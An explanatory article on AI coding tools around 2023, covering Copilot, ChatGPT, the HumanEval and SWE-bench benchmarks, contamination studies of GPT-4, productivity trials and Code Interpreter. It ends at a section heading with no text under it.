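# Coding with GPT-4 in 2023: test results, Code Interpreter and the first AI code editors

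## Code completion, chat and how generated code is tested

AI coding tools use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to write, explain or correct source code. They first reached ordinary programmers as code completion in 2021, when GitHub Copilot began suggesting the next lines of a program while the programmer typed. Chat-based coding spread after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let people request a whole program in plain English. In 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and a version of ChatGPT that ran the code it wrote, while other companies began to build code editors around language models.

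All of these tools work by predicting text. Given some text, a language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Source code is text, so the same procedure writes programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, which was made by further training OpenAI's GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. A version of Codex ran inside Copilot.

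A model with only this kind of training is a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is a request. Fortune (2022) reported that the base model GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well write more phrases of the same sort. Base models continue code the same way. When Chen and colleagues put subtle bugs in the prompt (the model's input text), Codex wrote worse code than it could otherwise produce, even if the prompt also included an instruction to write correct code.

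Post-training changes this behaviour. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers to requests, and the researchers tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same request, and the researchers trained a "reward model" to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a small post-trained model to those of a base model more than 100 times its size. The post-trained models also answered questions about code, although such requests were very rare in the tuning data.

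Most of the programming ability was probably there before the model was tuned to follow instructions. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI wrote that the tuning used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training, and that it unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out through prompts.

### The completion loop

Suppose a programmer needs a function that removes duplicate rows from a CSV file, a table in plain text. With Copilot running in the editor, the programmer types a name and a description:

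```python
def remove_duplicate_rows(in_path, out_path):
    """Copy a CSV file, dropping any row that has appeared before."""
```

After a moment, grey text appears below the cursor. A plausible suggestion would be:

```python
    seen = set()
    with open(in_path, newline="") as src, open(out_path, "w", newline="") as dst:
        writer = csv.writer(dst)
        for row in csv.reader(src):
            key = tuple(row)
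            if key not in seen:
                seen.add(key)
                writer.writerow(row)
```

GitHub (2021) opened the technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021. Copilot suggests whole lines or entire functions, which the programmer can accept with one key or dismiss by continuing to type.

Before the model suggests code, software in the editor selects what to include in its input. GitHub (2023) explained that models fast enough for Copilot could process only about 6,000 characters at a time, or a few pages of code. The first version used only the part of the current file before the cursor. GitHub's engineers later added matching snippets from other files open in the editor, and then the code after the cursor, so that the model could fill gaps in the middle of a file. They judged these changes by whether people accepted more suggestions, which is a convenient measure, though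 programmers can accept code that is wrong. Adding the code after the cursor raised acceptance by 10% in relative terms, and adding snippets from open files raised it by 5%.

In this loop the programmer does most of the thinking. The programmer decides that the function should exist, where it belongs and what its inputs and outputs are, and must then read and judge the suggestion. If the suggested code uses Python's `csv` module and the file does not import it, the programmer has to notice that the code will fail. Copilot's users seem to have accepted this work. GitHub reported in *Research* (2022), a post about a study of these users, that they did not much mind reworking a suggestion as long as it was a decent starting point.

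### The chat loop

In ChatGPT, the programmer starts the same job with a request such as "Write a Python script that removes duplicate rows from a CSV file." ChatGPT replies with a complete program, usually with an explanation and an example of how to run it. The programmer copies the program into an editor and runs it. Suppose it tries to store each row in a set as a list, which Python does not allow. The program stops with the message `TypeError: unhashable type: 'list'`. The programmer pastes the message into the chat, gets a corrected script and runs that. It works, except that two rows differing only by a trailing space both remain. The programmer describes the problem and receives a third version.

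Here the model produces the structure of the program as well as its lines. The programmer specifies the job in words, carries text back and forth, and tests. ChatGPT in its first months had no access to the file, to the rest of the project or to the result of a run, beyond what the user pasted in. (Code Interpreter later took over the running, and chat inside an editor took over much of the copying.)

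OpenAI expected people to use it this way. The post in which OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT opens with a sample conversation about faulty code in Go, a programming language. The model first asked for more context, then suggested that a channel (a pipe between parts of the program) was never closed. This was wrong, because the code already contained an instruction to close the channel when the function ended. Closing it a second time, as the model advised, makes a Go program crash. In the same post, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and that it usually guessed what the user meant when it would have been better to ask. In the CSV example, the trailing space is missed because the model guesses what "duplicate" means, and the user finds out what it guessed only afterwards.

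ChatGPT had more than a million users less than a week after launch, and AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) listed writing and debugging code among its uses. Direct comparisons of code completion and chat are scarce. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes one by Weber and co-authors, in which 24 people did three Python tasks with Copilot, a GPT-3 chat tool or web search. Participants completed more requirements per minute with either AI tool than with web search, though a study of 24 people is modest evidence.

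### HumanEval and pass@k

Chen and colleagues scored Codex by running the code it wrote. Before that, researchers had mostly measured how similar generated code looked to a reference solution. But there are many ways to write the same program, and the Codex team found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones.

HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems. For each one, the model gets the first line of a function and a description, typically with an example or two, and writes the rest. The generated function then runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful program can do no damage. There, unit tests call the function with known inputs and compare its output with the right answers. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the function must pass all of them. In one typical problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in even positions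 of a list. Codex passed that problem in 17% of its attempts.

The team wrote HumanEval's problems by hand to limit contamination. Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, which already held solutions to many published programming puzzles, so a good score on those puzzles might have reflected memorized solutions. This protection didn't last, because OpenAI put HumanEval on GitHub in 2021, where later models could train on it.

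Models choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one try and a broken one on the next. The score pass@k allows for this. It is the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests for a problem. To estimate it, a tester generates n programs, with n at least as large as k, counts the number c that pass, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

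The denominator is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n, and the numerator is the number of those picks in which every program fails. The fraction is therefore the chance that all k programs fail, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. The benchmark score is the average of that chance over all the problems.

Take a problem for which 3 of 10 programs pass. For k = 1, there are 7 ways to pick a failure out of 10 ways to pick anything:

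$$\text{pass@}1 = 1 - \frac{7}{10} = 0.30$$

For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five programs from ten, and 21 ways to pick five from the seven failures:

$$\text{pass@}5 = 1 - \frac{21}{252} \approx 0.917$$

A simpler way to calculate pass@5 uses only the failure rate of a single try, but Chen and colleagues showed that its estimates are too low on average. If each try fails 70% of the time, this method puts the probability that all five fail at 0.7⁵, which gives a pass@5 of about 0.832. The method is equivalent to putting each program back in the pool before drawing the next, so the same failure can count as several attempts.

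A model's score depends heavily on k, the number of tries it gets per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one try and about 70% with a hundred, while GPT-3 solved none with one try. But a high pass@100 is only useful to someone who can tell which of the hundred programs is correct. A version of Codex with extra tuning solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the unit tests to choose from 100 programs, and 44.5% when they chose the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. A programmer looking at a single grey suggestion has no unit tests for it, so their situation is much closer to pass@1.

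Even a perfect pass@1 would be little evidence of how well a model could do most of a programmer's job. The function for duplicate rows would make a good HumanEval problem, but only after somebody had decided what counts as a duplicate, which is often the hard part. A HumanEval problem also involves no existing code to understand or break, and nobody has to change the solution six months later. Codex also did badly on longer descriptions. When a description chained simple text operations, such as converting to lowercase and then removing every third character, each additional step cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three.

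HumanEval had only a handful of tests per problem, and wrong programs were passing them. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that a successor, HumanEval+, adds roughly 764 test cases to each problem to catch these errors. OpenAI still used HumanEval to present GPT-4 in 2023, but by spring 2026 the benchmark tracker CodeSOTA had leading models at around 95 to 97%, so the original benchmark no longer separates good models from one another.

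Model developers have since turned to tests built from real projects. The best known, SWE-bench, has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects, according to the programmer Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). Its problems involve existing code, which the earlier tests lacked, but contamination returned. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended dropping the version it had cleaned up and published in 2024. *Echoes of AI* (July 2025) reports what it describes as the first randomised trial of how easy AI-assisted code is to maintain.

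### The Copilot experiment

Benchmarks test a model without a programmer. As of early 2023, the best-known evidence on how code completion affected programmers was a trial by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). In May and June 2022 they recruited 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write a small HTTP server in JavaScript as fast as possible. An HTTP server answers requests for web pages, but this toy version only had to turn a request string into a response string. Both groups could search the web as usual. The clock stopped when the code passed twelve tests, which participants could see but not alter.

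Those who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those who finished without it took 161. That is 55.8% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The usual phrase "55.8% faster" is slightly inaccurate, because finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 means working at more than twice the speed.

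The average times cover only people who finished the task. GitHub's *Research* post on the trial gives completion rates of 78% with Copilot and 70% without, which is 35 people in each group, so the comparison leaves out ten people with Copilot and fifteen without it. If those people were mostly slow, leaving them out may well have made Copilot's advantage look smaller than it was. The difference in completion rates was not statistically significant. The popular finding that beginners gain most is not especially solid either, because the estimate for years of experience narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

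The bigger worry is that the task was a stock programming exercise, so Codex had very likely seen many similar programs in training. Participants started from a bare skeleton, with a precise description, and could see the tests. Their pay depended only on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Peng and colleagues said that they had not examined code quality and that the result might not carry over to other tasks or to large shared projects. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sell Copilot.

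Later trials suggest that the effect of AI tools on speed depends heavily on the setting. *Echoes of AI* cites an experiment at ANZ Bank, again with short self-contained tasks, in which about 100 people worked 42.3% faster with an AI assistant. But METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers working on their own projects in early 2025 took 19% longer with AI tools, even though those tools were far stronger than the Copilot of 2022.

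That slowdown has probably not lasted. In a follow-up that METR began in August 2025, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true gain is likely larger, but considers its data weak evidence of how much larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

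## What the GPT-4 report and "Sparks of AGI" said about coding

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published its own test results in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), including results from three programming tests. GPT-4 solved two-thirds of the HumanEval problems and a third of a set of interview puzzles, but its rating in programming contests put it in the bottom 5% of human competitors.

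| Test | Version of GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | base model | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| LeetCode, easy | post-trained | 31 of 41 | 12 of 41 |
| LeetCode, medium | post-trained | 21 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| LeetCode, hard | post-trained | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Codeforces rating | post-trained | 392 | 260 |

GPT-4 scored only slightly higher on HumanEval than the best earlier result, 65.8%, but it did so unaided. The earlier score came from CodeT, a system in which GPT-3.5 wrote many candidate programs and its own tests, and software ran the programs against the tests to choose one. The best unaided score by another company's language model was 26.2%, by Google's PaLM.

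GPT-4 solved 55 of 166 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, while GPT-3.5 solved 20. GPT-4's success rate fell from 76% on easy problems to 7% on hard ones.

### The Codeforces rating

Codeforces runs timed contests and rates competitors much as chess federations do. Competitors gain points when they do better than expected for their rating and lose points when they do worse.

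OpenAI rated GPT-4 on 10 recent contests of about six problems each, allowing ten attempts per problem. For each contest, it repeated the rating adjustment until the rating stopped changing, as if GPT-4 kept entering the same contest with the same result. It simulated every contest 100 times and averaged the final ratings.

This procedure heavily penalizes a contest in which the model solves no problems. The simulation repeats that result until the rating reaches 0, whereas a person would lose only some points for one bad contest. About half of the simulations ended at 0. If that share holds for GPT-4, the other half must have averaged about 780 to give its overall rating of 392. GPT-4 reached about 1300 on its best contest.

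So 392 is an average of many zeros and some respectable beginner's ratings. A more lenient method would probably have given a higher rating, but hardly a good one, since GPT-4 scored zero half the time even with ten attempts per problem.

### The HumanEval forecast

Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI recorded a prediction of how well it would do on HumanEval. The prediction rested on smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training). Across these models, pass rates roughly followed a curve:

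$$-\mathbb{E}[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

C is the training compute, on a scale where GPT-4's is 1, and α and k are positive constants. The left side is the negative logarithm of the model's pass rate on each problem, averaged over the problems. It is 0 for a model that always succeeds and grows as the model gets worse.

Suppose α is 0.5 and k is 0.1 (both numbers are invented). For a small model with C = 0.001:

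$$0.5 \times 0.001^{-0.1} \approx 0.998, \qquad e^{-0.998} \approx 0.37$$

For the full-size model with C = 1:

$$0.5 \times 1^{-0.1} = 0.5, \qquad e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$$

A thousand times more compute would thus raise the typical pass rate from 37% to 61%. The typical rate here is the geometric mean, which a few very hard problems lower more than they would an ordinary average. A forecaster instead starts by measuring several small models, finds the α and k that fit the results, and then sets C to 1.

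OpenAI left some problems out because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a small model never solved would make the average unusable. It restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of tries, and it excluded the 15 hardest. It sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that the other five predictions were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

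Predicting a coding score from models a thousand times smaller was an achievement, but the method only works for problems that the small models could sometimes solve. It can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that its predecessors never could, which is often what people most want to know. OpenAI suspected that the same curve holds for all of HumanEval, but no one can check because very low pass rates are too hard to measure.

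### Had GPT-4 seen the problems before?

OpenAI checked HumanEval for contamination by first removing the spaces and symbols from each test problem and from the training data. It then searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each problem, and counted the problem as contaminated if any of them appeared.

The search flagged 25% of HumanEval, or about 41 problems. Without them, GPT-4's score fell from 67.0% to 65.58%, a drop of 1.42 percentage points. OpenAI's table lists this as −2.12%, which is the relative change. These numbers imply that GPT-4 solved about 71% of the flagged problems, so having seen a problem's text seems to have helped only a little.

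That result is not reassuring, because OpenAI's search for test problems in its training data was unreliable. OpenAI acknowledged that the search misses problems whose wording differs slightly in the training data. It also compared only the questions, not the answers. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* that public code repositories often contain a solution without the problem it solves. A search for the problem's text would miss these solutions. Outsiders could not run a better search because OpenAI published nothing about how it built the training set.

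But they could compare old problems with new ones. Most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021, and Codeforces has published problems steadily since 2010. If GPT-4 works out its answers, it should do about as well on new problems as on old ones of similar difficulty. In March 2023 the engineer Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent easy ones.

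Twenty problems are not many, but larger studies found the same pattern. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, gave GPT-4 almost 5,000 Codeforces problems and submitted its programs to the site. These are the shares it solved when it always chose the likeliest next token:

| Difficulty on Codeforces's scale | Published October 2010 to September 2021 | Published October 2021 to November 2023 |
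|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 | 81.42% | 11.73% |
| 1200–1600 | 43.72% | 0% |
| 1700–2400 | 11.41% | 0% |

Even with five tries per problem, GPT-4 solved 20% of the easiest newer problems, compared with 94% of the older ones.

The drop is sudden and falls at the training cutoff. If Codeforces problems had only become harder for their rating as competitors improved, the decline would have been gradual. Huang and colleagues also ran a smaller open model, DeepSeek-Coder, on the easiest group of problems. On those from January 2020 to September 2021, GPT-4 scored 73% and DeepSeek-Coder 23%. On later problems, both scored about 12%. DeepSeek-Coder's own scores drop after March 2023, so it had probably trained on some of the problems that were new to GPT-4, which would have raised its score on the later set.

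To look for more direct evidence of the training data's influence, Roberts and colleagues counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub and tested whether GPT-4 did better on the problems that appeared more often, after allowing for difficulty. For problems from before the cutoff, the odds of passing a test were 4.5% higher for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count. For later problems, the estimated effect was zero, with a confidence interval of about 1.4% either way, so a shortage of recent problems does not explain the difference. They acknowledge that an unknown factor could affect both exposure and performance.

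These studies make it very likely that GPT-4 had learned many old Codeforces solutions, or something close to them, but they do not show that it could only recite. In the data of Roberts and colleagues, even among problems published after the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on the easier ones, which would be odd if it relied on memory alone.

They also make the rating of 392 look like one of the more trustworthy numbers in OpenAI's report. The contests behind it were recent, and it fits with GPT-4's poor results on new problems in the later studies. HumanEval is harder to judge because it has no later batch of problems to compare with, and its short functions resemble code that appears all over GitHub. Whether the model has memorized such a function may not matter to a programmer who needs it, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know how the model will handle unfamiliar work.

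Later models have shown the same weakness. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reported that GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, fell from 52.0% to 32.8% on Java tasks and from 35.8% to 21.6% on Scala tasks when the tasks were newer than its training data.

### "Sparks of AGI"

Later in March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly a person's range of abilities. Programming was a large part of their case.

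The Microsoft researchers tested an early version of GPT-4 before its release and reported a HumanEval score well above OpenAI's 67.0%. Because the model might have memorized HumanEval, they also tested it on 100 LeetCode problems posted after 8 October 2022, more than a year after most of the training data ends. They found that GPT-4 did about as well as the site's human users. In separate demonstrations, it wrote a working 3D browser game from a short description and helped to work out what a compiled program did.

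The gap on HumanEval probably comes mostly from post-training. OpenAI tested the base model, while the Microsoft team gave instructions to a version that could follow them. Public post-trained versions also scored far above 67%. Li and Murr (2024), in *HumanEval on LLMs Revisted in Late 2023*, measured 82.68% for the GPT-4 of June 2023 and 85.73% for a preview from that November. Their table shows a similar rise within the GPT-3.5 family, from 48.17% for the code model code-davinci-002 to 72.19% for ChatGPT. The 48.17% nearly matches the 48.1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5, so OpenAI may have used a base model there too.

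This seems to conflict with OpenAI's view that post-training barely changed what GPT-4 could do. OpenAI based that view on multiple-choice exams, where the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained one 74.0%. Choosing an answer from a list doesn't require a model to write what somebody asked for, so post-training could easily matter more for code. Other differences may also have contributed, since the versions were not identical and testers can word their prompts differently.

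The LeetCode test was a sensible way to address the worry about memorization. GPT-4 could hardly have copied solutions to problems that did not exist when it was trained, so the result is evidence of some ability to write new programs. But a new problem can closely resemble an old one. Huang and colleagues, most of whom also worked at Microsoft, named *Sparks* among the studies that had relied on LeetCode, and they preferred Codeforces, partly because its problems overlap little.

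They also argued that repeated attempts and plagiarism can distort measures such as the share of submissions a site accepts, a criticism that applies to the comparison with people. Codeforces instead rates a problem's difficulty by how competitors do during the contest. The "human users" of a practice site are a mixture of students, job seekers and experts, so matching them is an achievement for a program, but it doesn't indicate a clear level of skill.

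The good LeetCode result and the collapse on new Codeforces problems can both be right, because LeetCode's interview questions mostly call for standard techniques, while Codeforces contest problems are meant to need a new idea. OpenAI saw the same split when one model solved a third of its LeetCode problems but often none in a Codeforces contest. Huang and colleagues concluded that the drop cast doubt on GPT-4's actual reasoning abilities, which seems fair for hard algorithms but rather too sweeping for ordinary programming.

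The demonstrations are the weakest evidence, since the researchers chose them and readers cannot tell how often similar requests failed. But they included writing a longer program from a loose description, which HumanEval doesn't test and which many people would soon use GPT-4 to do. Li and Murr went further than their evidence allows when they took high HumanEval scores as a sign of emerging AGI, because the test consists of short functions.

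### Wrong programs that passed

Besides contamination, another reason to distrust HumanEval was that it tested each program on too few inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generated the extra tests in HumanEval+. For each problem, ChatGPT first wrote about 30 varied inputs. Software then made small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it had about a thousand more. To pass, a generated program had to give the same output as a correct reference program on every input.

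GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% because 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. ChatGPT made a similar mistake when asked for the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorted them correctly but then converted them to a Python set, which does not keep its items in order. The original tests happened not to expose the error.

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One, a function that checks dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets.

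GPT-4 remained clearly ahead of the 25 other models on the stricter test. Below it, two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval overtook ChatGPT. EvalPlus does not address contamination, because it uses the same problems as HumanEval, and a model that had memorized a correct solution would pass the extra tests too.

### SWE-bench

In October 2023 a group mostly at Princeton University published *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a test much closer to a programmer's job. It uses issues (bug reports and feature requests) from popular Python projects on GitHub, together with the changes that resolved them. The model receives the text of an issue and code from the project, and must write a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. Software applies the patch and runs the project's tests. For each issue, at least one test that used to fail must now pass, and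 other tests (a median of 51 per issue) must still pass, to show that the patch has not broken anything.

The projects average 438,000 lines of code, far more than any model of the time could read at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to choose which files to show. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. GPT-4 Turbo, a version from late 2023, resolved 1.31%. To save money, the researchers ran an earlier GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the problems, and they gave it the files that the human fix had changed. This version resolved 1.96% of the issues from before 2023 and none of the later ones.

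These scores understate what GPT-4 could do with better tools. In almost half the cases, the keyword search found none of the files that needed editing. The model also had only one chance to write its patch and couldn't run the code. But even when given the relevant passages from the right files, GPT-4 resolved only 3.4% of cases. Its ability to write a short function from a clear description didn't mean it could reliably find and fix a fault in a large program that somebody else wrote.

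Some SWE-bench issues were too vague to act on, and some of its tests were so specific that they could reject good programs, whereas HumanEval's tests let wrong ones through. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists these faults in SWE-bench among the reasons for SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up version that OpenAI later recommended dropping. By then models had clearly learned a lot about the projects in it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that read an issue's text but not the code named the faulty file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, compared with at most 53% for other projects.

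By late 2026 researchers were comparing leading models across several software engineering tests. The research group Epoch AI combines such tests into an index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on this index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 164. The index ranks models, but its points are not percentages of problems solved.

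Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) gives a rate that is easier to interpret. The company licensed private code from working businesses and gave coding agents ten tasks, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Fable 5.1 came first in September 2026, resolving 38.8%. This number can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 1.31%, because the tasks differ from those in SWE-bench and an agent can run its code and try again. Ten tasks is also a very small sample. But neither the code nor the solutions were on the public internet, so memorization is unlikely to explain the successes.

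## Code Interpreter: a model that runs its own code

In July 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying subscribers Code Interpreter, a mode in which GPT-4 could run the Python it wrote and use the results in its answer. Users could upload files for it to work on and download the files it made. They had to copy much less between the chat window and an editor, and people without an editor could now find the tool useful.

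OpenAI announced Code Interpreter on 23 March as one of its own plugins, or add-ons. TechCrunch described it alongside plugins from companies such as Expedia and Instacart. A limited group of testers tried it that spring. On 6 July, in a post that Search Engine Journal reproduced, OpenAI said that everyone with ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month subscription, would get it over the next week. OpenAI soon renamed it Advanced Data Analysis, according to release notes cited in Pluralsight's *ChatGPT's Code Interpreter is now Advanced Data Analysis* (2023).

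By January 2026 the feature could also run ten more programming languages, fetch files from the web and install extra packages, as Willison (2026) found in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*. (By late August, package installation seemed to have stopped working in ordinary chats, according to news.baeke.info (2026).) In July OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that analyses files and produces finished spreadsheets and reports. Willison noted that its sandbox, unlike the original one, could reach the internet.

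### How the loop worked

Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023) quotes OpenAI's description of the system: a Python interpreter in a firewalled sandbox, with some temporary disk space. A typical request went like this:

1. The user uploaded a file and asked a question in plain English. The file went onto the sandbox's disk, so it took up no room in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time.
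2. GPT-4 wrote a short Python program, perhaps only to print the column names and the first few rows.
3. The sandbox ran the program.
4. The output, or the error message if the program crashed, went back to GPT-4 as text.
5. GPT-4 either wrote another program or answered the user.

Steps 2 to 5 could repeat without help from the user. In *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5*, a Latent Space essay and recorded discussion from the weekend of the release, Willison described watching Code Interpreter fail four or five times before it reached a working solution. It made the same mistakes as ordinary ChatGPT, such as calling functions that don't exist, but it usually fixed them before giving its answer.

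The sandbox also kept variables and functions between steps, so Willison told GPT-4 to split a long program into small functions. The model could then answer the next question with five new lines that called those functions instead of rewriting fifty.

The 2023 version had several limits, most of which came up in the Latent Space discussion. It had no internet access, and it came with more than 330 Python libraries but could not download others. Willison had added more by uploading packages by hand, but that seemed to have stopped working by July. Uploads could not exceed 100 megabytes, though Willison got a 150-megabyte table in by compressing it first.

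Lost sessions were probably the most annoying problem. After a timeout, the conversation was still on the screen, but the uploaded files and everything in memory were gone. The conversation didn't show this loss, so GPT-4 sometimes kept writing code for the missing files, failing and trying again. It could also give wrong answers about its own tools. When GPT-4 replied that it couldn't draw, one of the hosts, who goes by swyx, thought OpenAI had removed that ability, but it drew after swyx insisted.

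### A spreadsheet with bad dates

Suppose the owner of a British shop uploads a year of daily sales and asks for a chart of monthly totals. The dates are plain text with the day first, so 25 January appears as `25/01/2023`. GPT-4 guesses that they follow the American order:

```python
import pandas as pd
df = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
df["date"] = pd.to_datetime(df["date"], format="%m/%d/%Y")
```

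There is no 25th month, so the program stops with an error:

`ValueError: time data '25/01/2023' does not match format '%m/%d/%Y'`

The message contains both the date and the format that failed, which is enough to work out the problem. The sales table is still in memory, so GPT-4 only has to rewrite the last line and add the chart:

```python
df["date"] = pd.to_datetime(df["date"], format="%d/%m/%Y")
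monthly = df.groupby(df["date"].dt.to_period("M"))["amount"].sum()
monthly.plot(kind="bar")
```

This runs, and the owner gets a correct chart. But a different repair would also have stopped the crash:

```python
df["date"] = pd.to_datetime(df["date"], format="%m/%d/%Y", errors="coerce")
```

The last setting leaves a blank wherever a date doesn't fit the format. The chart then loses all sales made after the 12th of each month, or 221 days out of 365. The remaining dates have day and month swapped, so 3 April counts as 4 March. Each bar shows the total for twelve days, one from each real month. A shop that earns most of its money in December would see twelve bars of about the same height, and nothing in the output would look like an error.

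### Errors that run cleanly

*Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) prints several of GPT-4's attempts at maths problems. In one, GPT-4 had to write the repeating decimal 0.5454... as a fraction. Its program crashed because it subtracted one equation from another in a way that Python does not allow. GPT-4 then subtracted the two sides separately and got the right answer, 6/11.

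Running code can also expose a mistake when the program doesn't crash but gives an absurd result. In another problem, GPT-4 had to calculate how long somebody must wait for a bus, and its program gave −311 minutes. GPT-4 rejected this because a wait cannot be negative. It then got 331 minutes twice and rejected that too, because the buses came every 20 minutes. It then changed its method and got 18 minutes, which is correct.

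A plausible wrong answer is much harder to catch. In one problem, GPT-4 had to find the angle at point B between points A and C. In one attempt, it reversed the direction of one side and got 60° instead of 120°. In another, it made the same mistake and then wrote a program to check the result. The check failed, but GPT-4 treated the check as wrong and kept 60°.

Data analysis may not have a single right answer to check against. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, gave an example in *What AI can do with a toolbox... Getting started with Code Interpreter* (2023), on the newsletter One Useful Thing. He uploaded a table of superheroes and asked for a model to predict their powers. Some numbers were missing, and GPT-4 filled the gaps with the column average. Mollick would have dropped those entries. Filling in averages makes a group look more uniform than it is and can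 hide real relationships, but it doesn't cause an error in Python.

The user's own instructions can cause the same problem. Willison uploaded a log of about 250,000 police calls to check whether a Whole Foods supermarket in San Francisco, which had closed amid reports of crime, really had an unusual number of them. Willison asked GPT-4 to compare the calls within 500 metres of the shop with those around a similar-sized Safeway. GPT-4 took about two minutes to write the distance formula, filter the calls and plot them by month. Willison took the chart to confirm that the Whole Foods had far more calls than normal for a supermarket. But a circle 500 metres in radius includes many streets and other businesses, so the chart compares two neighbourhoods at least as much as two shops.

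### The MATH experiment

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much running code helped GPT-4 on MATH, a 2021 collection of difficult competition-style problems. They gave the model no worked examples.

| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without Code Interpreter | 42.20% |
| Best earlier result, GPT-4 with progressive hints | 53.90% |
| Code Interpreter | 69.69% |
| Code Interpreter, told to check its answer with code | 73.54% |
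| The same, with a weighted vote over 16 solutions | 84.32% |

Unlike the other scores, the top score used 16 solutions to each problem. The final answer came from a weighted vote, in which answers that had passed GPT-4's own check counted for more than those where the check was inconclusive or had failed. This method does not require knowing the correct answer, as pass@k does, but it takes about 16 times as much computation.

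Running code may not explain the whole jump from 42% to 70%, since Code Interpreter possibly used a differently tuned version of GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by restricting Code Interpreter itself. Accuracy was 6.9 percentage points higher when it could run one program than when it could run none. Removing the limit raised accuracy further, especially on hard problems. This fits the idea that seeing a result and trying again helps in itself, although unlimited use of code also let GPT-4 break a problem into smaller steps.

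Checking helped only when GPT-4 did it with code. Asking it to check its answers in words lowered its score slightly, from 69.69% to 69.29%. Answers that passed a check by code were right about 96% of the time, but maths answers are unusually easy to test, because a number can be put back into an equation. There is no similar test for whether a shop owner wanted refunds left out of the monthly totals.

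MATH was public long before these tests, so having its problems in the training data could have raised any of the scores, but that hardly explains why the same model did better when it ran more programs. Later models have solved nearly all of MATH, even without running code.

### Did GPT-4 get worse at writing code?

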